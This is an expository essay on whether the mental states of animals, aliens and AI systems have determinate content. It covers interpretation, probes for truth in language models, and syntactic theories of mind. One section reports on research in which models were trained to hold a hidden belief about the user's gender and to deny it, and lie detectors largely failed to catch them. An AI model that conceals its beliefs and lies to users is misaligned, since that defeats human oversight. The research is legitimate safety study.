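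This last claim is true only of the list of numbers the model starts with. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the network then updates the list based on the surrounding words. By the later layers, "bat" can have different activations in a passage about caves than in one about cricket. This difference may not amount to an intention, but a difference of this sort could settle which meaning is relevant. Hattangadi and Schoubye also argue that a set of such lists is open to infinitely many interpretations. But if that were enough to deprive a model's words of meaning, we would need to know why the same argument doesn't apply to the firing of Sita's neurons.

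Even if a model's words refer, that is little evidence that it has beliefs. When a photocopier copies Shakespeare's name, the copy refers to him, but the photocopier doesn't believe anything about him. Grindrod likewise argues that models can use words meaningfully, but doubts that their inner states meet the conditions for mental content. Inherited reference also doesn't help us determine what dogs or aliens think, since they have not learned any words from us.

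Cappelen and Dever apply externalism to the AI system itself. They imagine a system called SmartCredit that gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550, and ask why that number is an assessment of her creditworthiness. The number may mean what it does because of SmartCredit's training and its role in society, much as a banknote is valuable because of how people use it, not because of its fibres. Cappelen and Dever think it is a mistake to look for the answer only in the network's calculations.

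Cappelen and Dever also argue that existing externalist theories are too closely tied to human beings. On one explanation, a man's visual experience represents a snake, rather than a thin strip of black, red and yellow, because his ancestors had to avoid snakes. No AI system has ancestors of that kind, so we need a more general version of the explanation, and it is not obvious how general it should be. According to Lederman and Mahowald, Cappelen and Dever's answer makes the meaning of new text depend on what somebody could come to know by reading it. That may be a sensible standard for a bank's computer, but it makes content depend on an interpreter after all.

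### Could we reinterpret "cause"?

Lewis replied to Putnam that the causal connection itself fixes reference, however we reinterpret the word "causes". This reply is especially convincing for a frog, which has no words to reinterpret. Small dark things cause its cells to fire regardless of how we interpret "causes".

Our word "represents" may also be indeterminate. The frog's state stands in different causal relations to the light on its eye, the fly and the food its ancestors ate. If the relations that Neander and Millikan describe fit our use of "represents" equally well, and neither is more natural than the other, there may be no fact about which one we mean. It would then be indeterminate whether the frog's state represents food. But the indeterminacy would be in our word, because the state would definitely stand in both relations.

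### Does experience fix content?

Other philosophers conclude that causes and functions are not enough to fix content. According to *phenomenal intentionality*, our mental states get their contents at least partly from conscious experience, meaning what it is like to see, feel or think something. Goldstein and Levinstein mostly set such views aside because it is hard to say whether AI systems have experiences.

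John Searle's "Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person" (1987) is a reply to Quine. Searle said that he knew in his own case that he meant *rabbit* by "rabbit" and not *undetached rabbit-part*. If all his behaviour is compatible with both, he argued, then the facts about behaviour don't include all the facts about meaning. He concluded that Quine had refuted behaviourism, not the idea that meanings are determinate.

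Quine could answer that Searle's report proves little. "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits" sounds certain on any interpretation, because anyone who reinterprets "rabbit" will reinterpret "rabbits" the same way. Searle would reply that he is aware of what he means before he puts it into words, so he isn't relying on the sentence. This reply is plausible, but it doesn't explain what makes it true that he means rabbits.

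Terence Horgan and George Graham argue in "Phenomenal Intentionality and Content Determinacy" (2012) that thinking about a rabbit feels different from thinking about an undetached rabbit-part, and that this difference in experience makes the contents different. Critics doubt that thoughts have a distinctive feel of their own. Someone thinking about a rabbit may silently say the word and picture long ears, but the picture would fit a collection of attached parts equally well.

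Adam Pautz gives experience a more limited role. In "Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?" (2013), he holds that sensory experiences have contents by their nature, so that an experience of a round red thing could not have been an experience of a square blue one. He thinks the contents of beliefs depend on both these experiences and how the beliefs function. In later work, he combines this view with Lewis's approach, on which the right interpretation makes a subject reasonable given its evidence, and experience can supply that evidence. If we knew what the alien experiences when it senses a magnetic field, we would have a better idea of what it could reasonably believe.

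Experience does less to fix what Fido believes. Dogs very probably have experiences, and squirrels smell different from cats. But if the mechanical squirrel looks and smells exactly like a real one, Fido's experience is the same whichever he is chasing, so it can't show whether he believes that there is a squirrel or a furrel in the tree.

If determinate content requires experience, a system without experience has no determinate content of its own, as Horgan and Graham accept. Such a system could still process information and produce sentences that mean something to us, as a book's sentences do. For a language model without experiences, there would be no fact about whether its Golden Gate Bridge direction was about the bridge or the words, except relative to our purposes in describing it. Nobody knows how to tell whether a language model has experiences, so on this view we also couldn't tell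 whether its states had determinate contents, even if we knew every number inside it.

But experience does not seem to settle whether someone means plus or quus. Kripke considered the suggestion that meaning addition by "plus" is an experience with its own special quality. He asked us to suppose that a person has a peculiar headache whenever she thinks of the plus sign. She could not work out from the headache whether to answer 125 or 5 when asked for 68 + 57. She could have the same feeling while meaning either function, since the two agree in every case she has considered.

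Defenders of phenomenal intentionality can reply that the experience of understanding "plus", unlike a headache, presents addition by its nature. They would then have to explain how a brief experience can settle the right answer for infinitely many pairs of numbers, most of which nobody will ever think of. Pautz could appeal instead to what it is reasonable for the person to mean, or argue that addition is more natural than quaddition, the function that "quus" stands for. But addition is the more natural function for a pocket calculator to represent as well. If naturalness settles what the person means, a calculator's lack of experience is no reason to think that what it represents is indeterminate.

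## Do an AI system's internal states reveal one set of beliefs?

A chess program wins most of its games but occasionally blunders. We would naturally say that it wants to win and sometimes plans badly, but we could also say that it wants to lose and plans so badly that it usually wins. Both accounts fit every move it makes. Looking inside the program seems to make it much easier to choose between them, but how much it helps depends on what an interpreter is entitled to assume about goals and beliefs.

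### Goals from behaviour alone

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how general this problem is. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system watches people to learn what they want, but its argument also applies to subjects other than people. A *policy*, π, gives the action that a subject takes in each situation. A *reward function*, R, represents the subject's goals by giving each action in each situation a number between -1 and 1. A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all the subject's skills and biases. A planner and a reward function fit the subject's behaviour when p(R) = π.

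Even if the interpreter knows the whole policy, and so can predict every action, every possible reward function still fits, because we can pair each one with a planner that outputs that policy whatever the reward function is.

That planner looks contrived, and scientists usually avoid contrived hypotheses by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measured each pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They found that several absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.

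| Planner | Reward function | Resulting account of the chess program |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the program makes, 0 for any other | It wants to make exactly the moves it makes, and plans perfectly |
| Outputs π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | It wants nothing and moves by reflex |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | -1 for each move the program makes, 0 for any other | It always does what it least wants to do |

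For any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. We can build each of the three pairs in the table from the policy with a few extra lines of code, so all three are close to the simplest possible.

The account on which the program wants to lose comes from reversing a sensible pair. Let -p be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that -p(R) = p(-R). Then

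-p(-R) = p(R) = π.

Two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a description, so simplicity does not distinguish wanting to win from wanting to lose.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the length of a description depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest description, much as Goodman's speaker could treat "grue" as the simple word. They exclude such languages by requiring that a reasonable language have short expressions for operations like reversing a sign. They also conjecture, without proving it, that the sensible account of a human is more complex than the absurd ones. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for things, and a full account of a person would have to specify the size of this effect on her offers for chocolate and for wine. The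 conjecture is less convincing for a chess program, whose code may consist of a goal and a search for moves that achieve it. But even then the absurd pairs would be at most slightly longer, so simplicity would give us little reason to reject them.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that it makes no practical difference which of two physical theories we use if they make the same predictions, but it does matter which goal we attribute to a person. A tutor who thinks that a beginner wants to lose, for example, will give her terrible advice. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, some goal that fits the person's behaviour would make the helper's choices at least half as bad as the worst possible ones.

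Behaviour can reveal much more if the interpreter already knows how the subject plans. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that watching a perfect planner in every possible kind of environment is enough to determine its goals, apart from harmless differences of scale. In 2021 Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch proved a similar result for subjects whose imperfect choices follow a known formula. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about what others want must share *normative assumptions* that they did not learn from observation. These are assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

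Lewis's principle of rationalization is an assumption of this kind. It rules out the interpretation that the chess program wants to lose, because wanting to lose gives it no reason to make its moves. But the principle is not enough to identify which moves are mistakes. A father who plays a weak move against his daughter may have overlooked something, or he may want her to win. We could look for further evidence, such as whether he winces when she takes his queen. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise assume that the person has a true reward function which her policy does not reveal, so their result establishes underdetermination, in this report's terms. It establishes indeterminacy only if nothing besides behaviour is relevant to what a subject wants.

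*Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) argues that the process behind the behaviour is relevant too. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, until investigators discovered that he was reading unintentional cues from people who knew the answers. When a child or a crow solves a puzzle, we have some reason to think that its brain works like ours. We have no such reason with a language model, whose training data may also include many similar puzzles from the internet. Grzankowski therefore recommends examining how the model produces its answers. Hans's case also shows how much well-designed tests of behaviour can reveal, since his investigators discovered the cues by using blinkers and questioners who did not know the answers.

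### The thought log

Chalmers distinguishes versions of radical interpretation by the facts they start from. Davidson's interpreter starts from behaviour and Lewis's from all the physical facts. An interpreter of an AI system can start from computational facts, which for a neural network are its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. The interpreter also uses any relevant facts about the network's environment. Researchers can know nearly all the computational facts, so they can attempt in practice the kind of interpretation that Lewis only imagined for Karl.

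Chalmers proposes a *thought log*, a running list of a system's propositional attitudes that another system would compile from these facts. In his example, the log of a chess-playing program lists the goal of winning, then the judgment, with a confidence of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A complete log may be impossible, since anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, and so on without end. The log could instead list only active judgments or the most important attitudes.

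Chalmers argues that such a log is possible if we assume a complete psychosemantic theory. We could then combine the theory with complete knowledge of an AI system's computations and environment to derive the system's attitudes. He admits that nobody has such a theory, that there may not be one, and that use-based theories often leave contents indeterminate.

Looking inside a chess program can count against some accounts of what it wants. Suppose we find that the program scores the positions each move could lead to, then makes the move with the highest score. If we change the code so that checkmating the opponent counts as bad, the program starts making losing moves. This is hard to explain if the program wants nothing and moves by reflex.

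The reversed account is harder to rule out by inspecting the code. Someone could claim that the score measures how much the program dislikes a move, and that it always makes the move it dislikes most. Choosing the highest score is the same operation as choosing the lowest negated score, so we can't refute this claim from the code alone. To rule it out, we need the principle that a system tends to do what it believes will bring about what it desires. Chalmers thinks this principle is plausibly part of what it is to have beliefs and desires, in which case the reversed account misuses the word "desire". That seems right, but then the log depends on this principle as well as on the facts about the code.

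If the program wins about 80% of the games in which it outputs 0.8, we have good reason to interpret that number as its confidence that it will win. But suppose it learned only by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. Then the number might represent its chance of beating its actual opponent, or its chance of beating an equally good one. The two were the same throughout training. Against a beginner, the program would win more than 80% of the time, so 0.8 would be too low on the first interpretation but could still be accurate on the second.

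### Reading a board from activations

Researchers usually look for contents in a network by training a *probe*, a separate and often very simple program that takes the network's activations as input. A *linear* probe computes a weighted sum of the activations. To find out whether a network represents that a square on a game board is occupied, researchers record the network's activations in many positions, label each position "occupied" or "empty" for that square, and adjust the probe's weights until it gives the right labels. They then test the probe on new positions.

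In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. As Chalmers describes, they then trained probes to read the board's state from the network's activations, including whether there was a black disc on the square e4. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. So the researchers changed the activations from the pattern for a black disc on e4 to the pattern for a white one. The network then made moves that suited a board with a white disc there. This is much better evidence than the probe alone that the network represents the board, because the pattern has the right effects as well as the right causes.

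The network could still represent the disc in more than one way. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found later in 2023 that linear probes worked much better when they classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. If we know whose turn it is, we can work out either description from the other. But a black disc belongs to the player about to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next, and the activations changed to match. This evidence, which the moves alone could not provide, is a reason to prefer "my disc is on e4" to "a black disc is on e4" as a description of what the network represents.

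Othello is an unusually easy case, because researchers know the true state of the board and can check the probe against it. Chalmers points out that checking is much harder in realistic cases, and that researchers normally have to choose a proposition before they can train a probe for it, whereas a log would have to include propositions nobody thought to look for. He describes a partial solution by Jiahai Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to find names and another to find countries, then used a third to work out which name went with which country. From a description of a small imaginary world, they could recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. This method distinguishes a system's propositions from its concepts, but only for the kinds of names and relations the researchers chose.

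### Looking for truth inside a language model

Researchers could look for a general sign that a language model takes a sentence to be true, instead of training a probe for each proposition. If such a sign existed, they could run any sentence through the model and tell whether the model believed it. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on the activations that true and false sentences produced, and the probes classified other sentences as true or false with high accuracy.

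*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes further tests of these probes, using sentences with "not". The original sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but left out "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, adding sentences with "not" reduced the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60% (guessing would give about 50%), even after training on some other sentences with "not". The probes had found a feature that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself.

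*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) helps to explain this failure. Probes trained on simple positive statements worked almost perfectly from the model's fourth layer. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. Random errors would not produce so consistent a reversal. One explanation is that when the model reads "Paris is not the capital of France", the activations in these layers reflect whether Paris is the capital and do not yet take account of the "not". In the middle layers, the probes gave the right answers for both kinds of statement.

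What a researcher finds therefore depends heavily on where she looks. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether every language model represents truth along a single direction in its activations, but reports that probes for truthfulness generalised well. Azaria and Mitchell's earlier probes did not find such a representation, but this does not show that models lack one.

A probe that generalises well may still not be detecting belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied probes trained on plain text to text in chat format. True statements scored higher than false ones 92% of the time in Llama 3.3 70B and 99% of the time in the smaller Qwen 3 8B. According to the paper, however, the probes may be detecting how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it.

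In the same study, a second probe could distinguish falsehoods that people of a particular era believed from other falsehoods. The direction it used was almost at right angles to the direction for truth, which suggests that the model represents what is true separately from what people of the time accepted. If so, we have less reason to interpret the truth direction as representing what people accept.

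### Beliefs that a model denies having

A harder test for probes is to detect what a model believes when it says something else. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, identifies a problem that affects every such test. Suppose engineers train a model to say that the sky is green. The model may be lying, it may have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may have learned to produce those words without any belief about the sky. A detector that reports no lie is wrong only in the first case. The paper reviews seven families of models that researchers had trained to have hidden traits, and finds little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

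Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models that write out their reasoning before answering. One type treats every user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. Asked directly, it reasons that it knows the user is female but should deny it, then says it has no information. To check that this was more than a memorised response, the researchers wrote new questions in which gender mattered indirectly. In 78% of cases, the better of the two underlying models gave answers that fitted the gender it was trained to assume.

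They tested several detectors on these models, and on ordinary models they had simply instructed to lie. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Models instructed to lie | Models trained to hide a belief |
|---|---|---|
| Probe applied to the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied to its reply when asked whether it lied | 0.81 | 0.65 |
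| Classifier using its replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The drop looks slightly worse than it is, because each detector counts an answer as a lie only if its score is above a cut-off, and a badly placed cut-off can hide useful information. The first probe still scored a lie higher than an honest answer about 75% of the time. But that is far too unreliable for deciding what a particular model believes, and Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about models' beliefs.

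A second language model that read the written reasoning did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. However, the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief, so this detector had an advantage. They describe the underlying difficulty as a kind of circularity, because testing a lie detector requires knowing what a model believes, and finding that out is already a form of lie detection.

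It is also debatable whether these models have the beliefs in question. The model that treats users as women has no evidence about their gender. Williams holds that the best interpretation of a subject is the one that makes it most reasonable. On that view, we might say instead that the model is following a rule to treat users as women and not to say so. Its training supports this reading, since the researchers first gave a model written instructions to behave this way, then trained it on edited versions of the results without the instructions. On the other hand, the model writes in its reasoning that the user *is* female, and it applies this to new tasks. The two interpretations predict the same results for nearly everything the researchers measured. We might distinguish them by telling the model that the user is a man called Pierre and checking whether it shows surprise or just keeps using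 feminine endings.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for finding beliefs inside language models are too fragile to give the results we need, and that interpretation should be grounded in behaviour. The experiments support their criticism of current methods. But behavioural evidence has the weaknesses that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, and they are worse when a model is hiding something. The Othello study suggests combining internal and behavioural evidence, since its most convincing results came from changing the network's activations and observing what it did next.

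### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for deciding whether something inside a language model represents beliefs. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires that, on subjects we would expect the model to know about, most of the sentences the representation marks as true are true. This requirement serves as a principle of charity. Lewis would instead ask whether the beliefs are reasonable given the model's evidence, but Herrmann and Levinstein think this is too hard to test for a model trained on much of the internet.

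*Coherence* requires the model's true and false marks to be consistent with one another. If the model marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rephrasing a sentence should not change its mark. The early truth probes did not meet this standard.

*Uniformity* requires the same method of reading the marks to work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. Otherwise we could not use the method to find out what the model believes about subjects where we don't know the answers.

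*Use* requires the representation to guide what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to bring when going out in the rain. If we change its activations so that it no longer represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, and it then recommends a newspaper instead, we have evidence that it was using that belief.

These standards exclude some bad interpretations. If we reversed every mark, so that the model counted as believing everything we had thought it disbelieved, the new interpretation would fail the standard of accuracy. But more than one interpretation can still meet the standards.

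Davidson's shifted interpretation of "Rome" leaves every sentence true in the same circumstances as the ordinary interpretation does. All four standards concern which sentences the model marks as true and how it uses those marks, so both interpretations meet them equally well.

A more worrying rival interpretation gives the beliefs different truth conditions. The marks could mean "this is true according to the texts I learned from" instead of "this is true". Testing accuracy does little to separate the two interpretations, because researchers have to use settled facts, and the texts are mostly right about those. The interpretations can also be about equally coherent, as long as the texts mostly agree with one another, and they are equally uniform, since they interpret the same marks. If altering the marks makes the model's advice worse, we can say either that the model represents the truth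 less accurately or that it represents the content of the texts less accurately.

The interpretations conflict where most writers are wrong, as in the imagined case where they called the Golden Gate Bridge the longest in the world. Herrmann and Levinstein recognise the general problem and give the example of a representation that marks sentences as both true and easy to verify online. Further experiments can help. If a model had separate marks for "true" and "widely written", and stopped using the first when shown that the writers were mistaken, we would have a good reason to interpret the first as being about the world. If it had only one kind of mark and responded only to text, there might be no fact about which interpretation was right. The four standards are therefore more useful for deciding whether a model has something like beliefs than for deciding what those beliefs are.

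### Would a log reflect the interpreter's choices?

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, applies this worry to the thought log. Several incompatible sets of attitudes may meet every constraint we place on interpreting an AI system. If so, the abstract argues, there may be no unique series of beliefs and desires to recover, and the log will depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. People who read the log to find out whether the system is trustworthy would then be learning partly about the interpreter.

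The argument depends on *interpretivism*, the view that a subject has whatever attitudes the best interpretation assigns to it. On this view, if several interpretations tie for best, there is no fact about which one is right. Someone who rejects interpretivism could take the tie to show only that the interpreter's constraints are incomplete. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretivism or justify constraints strict enough to single out one set of attitudes.

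Chalmers can accept the first option, because his proposal doesn't depend on interpretivism. He needs a psychosemantic theory, but it could be one on which content depends on what causes a state or what training selected it for. Even on theories of that kind, though, the fly and the small dark moving thing were rival candidates for the content of the frog's state. Someone would still have to defend one such theory over the others, or at least explain why their disagreements don't matter for AI systems.

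He could also accept the second option and add constraints, such as Lewis's naturalness or Williams's substantive rationality. This need not make the log arbitrary. The principle that systems tend to pursue what they desire is a constraint, but someone who uses it to deny that the chess program wants to lose is not expressing a personal preference. The objection is stronger where reasonable people would choose different constraints. An interpreter who requires accuracy and one who requires reasonable beliefs could examine the same activations and disagree about whether a model believes that its user is a woman, so their logs would differ.

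Another reply is to make the log less specific. Chalmers suggests that there are several notions of belief, and that disputes over which one is really belief are partly verbal. A log could include the notion of belief used, and list several contents, or a range of confidence, when the facts did not favour one. This would accurately record a tie over whether a disc is "black" or "mine". It would be less helpful to someone who wanted to know whether a system was trying to deceive her, if the tied interpretations disagreed about that.

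The abstract does not give a pair of interpretations that would tie in this way for an actual system, so it shows that a log might be indeterminate, but not how much of it would be. Once we accept the principle about desire, the chess program's goal of winning seems determinate, but the exact content of the number 0.8 does not.

### Unstable and indeterminate beliefs

Language models sometimes give different answers to the same question when somebody rephrases it. Suppose a model says in a geography quiz that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but says in a story about a tourist that it is Sydney. The model may be making a definite but different judgment in each setting, so the inconsistency alone doesn't show that there is no fact about what it believes. Chalmers suggests that such a model has no stable belief, and compares it to people whom the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes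 as "in-between" believing something and not believing it.

A belief is unstable if it changes too easily, and indeterminate if several contents fit it equally well even when nothing changes. We can look for instability by asking a model the same question in many ways. To look for indeterminacy, we would hold the prompt, the activations and everything else fixed, and ask whether one content fits the facts better than the others. A model that answers "Canberra" every time we ask for Australia's capital has a stable belief, even if we can't settle whether the belief is about Canberra or about what people write about Canberra.

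Instability can make it indeterminate what the model believes in general. Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". According to Chalmers, the edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but didn't name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called". Each answer may reflect a definite judgment. But only some of the model's behavior fits a standing belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, so neither "yes" nor "no" fully describes whether it has that belief, much as with the compulsive thief's desire for the scarf.

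We should also distinguish instability across settings from partial confidence. A model that answers "Canberra" in seven settings out of ten might be 70% confident in that answer throughout, or it might be completely confident of "Canberra" in those seven settings and completely confident of "Sydney" in the other three. We couldn't tell these cases apart from a log that recorded only the model's average confidence in "Canberra".

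Language models also forget in a way that people do not. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a standard model begins each conversation in the same state, without anything it learned from the previous user. This is partly why they were reluctant to require beliefs to last over time. If a user tells a model that her name is Anna and it calls her Anna until the conversation ends, it may have a definite belief about her name during that conversation.

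## Does describing a mind by its syntax avoid the problem?

Fido's state may be about squirrels or furrels, and a language model may mark sentences as true or as widely written. We may not have to choose between these descriptions if we only want to explain what the dog or the model does next. Stich proposed in 1983 that psychology should describe inner states by their form and causal interactions, without mentioning what they are about. He called this the *syntactic theory of mind*. He was proposing a kind of theory for psychologists to construct, and did not construct one himself.

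Given "If the morrel is tarn, the plim is full" and "The morrel is tarn", anyone can conclude "The plim is full" without knowing what a morrel is, because the step depends only on form, that is, on how the words are arranged. A computer can take the same step. Stich thought of the mind as a kind of computer whose workings respond only to the form of its states.

### Laws about form

A syntactic theorist begins by specifying a set of formulas, such as P, Q and "if P then Q", with rules for building longer formulas out of shorter ones. She then supposes that certain types of brain state in each subject correspond to certain formulas. Finally, she states the laws of psychology in terms of the formulas, so that causal relations among the states mirror formal relations among the formulas. Stich used "B-state" for a state that works roughly like a belief. One of his laws is, in essence:

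If a subject has a B-state mapped to "if A then B" and comes to have a B-state mapped to A, the subject will come to have a B-state mapped to B.

The law applies to any formulas A and B, but it holds only if nothing interferes. Suppose Anna is going to a tennis match when it starts to rain, and an alien that navigates by magnetic fields notices something we have no words for.

| Formula | State in Anna | Content in Anna | State in the alien | Content in the alien |
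|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Neural pattern 1 | It is raining | Chemical pattern 1 | No translation |
| If P then Q | Neural pattern 2 | If it is raining, the match is off | Chemical pattern 2 | No translation |
| Q | Neural pattern 3 | The match is off | Chemical pattern 3 | No translation |

The law predicts the third state from the first two in both subjects. The alien's states need not physically resemble Anna's, because the theorist may use a different mapping for each subject.

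Three states are too few to justify the alien's mapping. Patterns 1 and 2 would also produce pattern 3 if pattern 1 were the conditional and pattern 2 its "if" part. But pattern 1 might also combine with a fourth pattern to produce a fifth. A simple conditional always leads to the same conclusion, so it would then be more natural to treat pattern 1 as P, and the second and fourth patterns as "if P then Q" and "if P then R". Fewer mappings fit as we find more such connections.

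A brain state has its syntactic properties because of how it interacts with other states, so we could not discover its syntax by examining one piece of the brain in isolation. Stich (2011), in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, first published in 1991, warns against imagining sentences in a box in the head, where we might read their form directly.

Several arguments for indeterminacy do not affect a syntactic description. A proxy function changes what a name refers to but leaves the name and every formula containing it unchanged. Likewise, we can map Fido's state to a formula without deciding between squirrels and furrels. Kripke's problem is harder to avoid. The alien might follow a rule that agrees with Stich's law for short formulas but differs from it for formulas too long for the alien ever to form. Stich could reply that his laws only describe what a subject is disposed to do, but he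 would still have to say which departures from a law are breakdowns and which show that the subject follows a different law.

### Who falls outside laws about content?

Stich preferred syntactic laws mainly because they cover more subjects. He imagined telling Mrs T, shortly before her death, that if McKinley was assassinated, then he is buried in Ohio. She replies that in that case he is buried in Ohio. The syntactic law about "if A then B" explains her reply. To explain it by content, we would have to say that she believes McKinley was assassinated, but most people deny that someone who no longer knows what an assassination is can believe this. Stich expected the same difficulty with young children, people from very different cultures, and animals.

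Egan (1989), in *What's Wrong with the Syntactic Theory of Mind*, denies that syntactic theories can capture psychological laws that content-based theories miss. *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism* (Aydede 1998) contains one way to defend her claim. A psychologist can state a law for all contents without listing them, such as the law that a subject who believes that p, and believes that if p then q, will come to believe that q. This law covers the alien as long as its states have contents, even if we can't translate them.

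The reply works for content that we cannot express, but less well for indeterminate content. If there is no fact about what Mrs T's state is about, it is unclear whether any proposition p fits her, but the syntactic law still applies. Syntactic laws therefore have a smaller advantage than Stich thought, and that advantage is greatest for subjects whose states have few connections with one another.

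Stich also argued that psychologists shouldn't mention content even when it is clear. His example was a molecule-for-molecule replica of himself on a distant planet. When Stich says "Eisenhower played golf", he means the president whose hand he almost shook in 1956, while the replica means some other statesman. Their beliefs have different contents, and one could be true and the other false. But the two men are exactly alike inside, so Stich held that psychology should explain them in the same way. One objection is that they don't do the same things, since only Stich would shake Eisenhower's hand. Stich would describe the handshakes without regard to whose hand it is, but many of his critics saw no reason why psychology must do so.

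Fodor accepted that psychology should treat the replicas alike, but proposed to do it with *narrow content*, the part of a belief's content that doesn't depend on the believer's surroundings. It is a function that gives the belief's ordinary content for each setting the believer might be in. Fodor worried that narrow content might be inexpressible, since Stich and his replica can each report their belief in the ordinary way, but neither report expresses what the two beliefs have in common.

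Stich thought this was easy to fix. We can say that a person "believes that [Eisenhower played golf]", with brackets, if she or any exact replica of her believes that Eisenhower played golf. Sometimes two bracketed reports describe the same state. If a southerner has aluminium pots, and his replica lives in the north, where people use the word "aluminium" for molybdenum, then each believes that [pots are typically aluminium] and that [pots are typically molybdenum]. Stich's main complaint was that narrow content sorts states differently from syntax. If the mind's workings depend only on syntax, we could not state many of its laws in terms of narrow content. He added that narrow content inherits the vagueness of ordinary content, because we define it from ordinary reports of belief.

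### What content explains

Egan also argues that content-based theories readily explain many regularities in behaviour that syntactic theories seem unable to explain. Suppose that one driver sees a sign saying that the bridge ahead is closed, another hears it on the radio, and a third gets a message from her sister in Portuguese. All three turn round. The obvious explanation is that they have all learned that the bridge is closed. Stich could map their states to the same formula because the states have similar effects. But the drivers may act quite differently, for example by pulling into a farm gate or phoning to cancel a visit, and Stich would have to say why these effects count as similar without mentioning closed bridges.

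Crane (1990) develops this difficulty in *The Language of Thought*. A man can greet a friend by waving, saying "hi", punching him playfully on the arm or pretending to ignore him. These movements have almost nothing physical in common, but Crane argues that they are all greetings because their causes share some content. A syntactic theorist who wants to explain greetings has therefore used content to decide what to explain. If she explains only the movements, she avoids content, but she no longer explains the same things as ordinary psychology. Stich admitted that the vocabulary he needed to describe behaviour might not exist yet.

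Fodor took a position between Stich's and the view that content itself acts on neurons. He agreed that the mechanisms of thought respond only to form, but he held that the laws of psychology still refer to content and that the brain carries out those laws through formal operations. On this view, we could describe every step of Anna's reasoning without mentioning rain, but the law it illustrates would still be about what people believe. Egan later accepted part of Stich's view, holding in *In Defense of Narrow Mindedness* that content plays no role in determining which states a computational theory describes. Content could still help explain what a system does in some other way.

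A purely syntactic theory has to do without the concepts of truth and error. Suppose iron ore beneath a hill distorts the magnetic field, so the alien flies away from its nest. A syntactic theorist can report that a certain state occurred, that it usually occurs in other conditions and that it caused a turn to the left, but not that the alien was wrong, because a formula without an interpretation is neither true nor false. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* quotes Dretske's view that the capacity to get things wrong gives a system something like meaning when it gets them right.

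The theory also leaves out whether a subject's reasons are good ones. Suppose she regularly infers P from Q and "if P then Q". For example, she knows that if it is raining, the match is off, hears that the match is off and concludes that it is raining. This is bad reasoning, since the match might be off because a player is ill. A syntactic theorist would write another law about which states follow which. The theorist could add that the inference breaks a rule of logic, but logicians prefer their rule because it never leads from truths to a falsehood, and a purely syntactic description leaves out truth. Stich could reply that a scientist's job is to explain how people reason, not to evaluate their reasoning. That is fair for some purposes, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted to know whether a language model was mistaken or lying.

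### Trains and timetables

Crane's other objection is that, without content, Stich cannot justify calling the structure he finds *syntax*. Most of a brain state's physical properties, such as its exact chemistry, have nothing to do with syntax. Fodor can pick out the syntactic ones as those that allow states with certain contents to cause the right inferences and actions. Stich cannot, because this relies on content. His illustrations used formulas that roughly correspond to English sentences, and he told readers to ignore the correspondence. But Crane points out that describing a creature's states without mentioning their content does not show that they have none. Linguists can often describe French grammar without discussing what French sentences mean, yet the sentences still have meaning.

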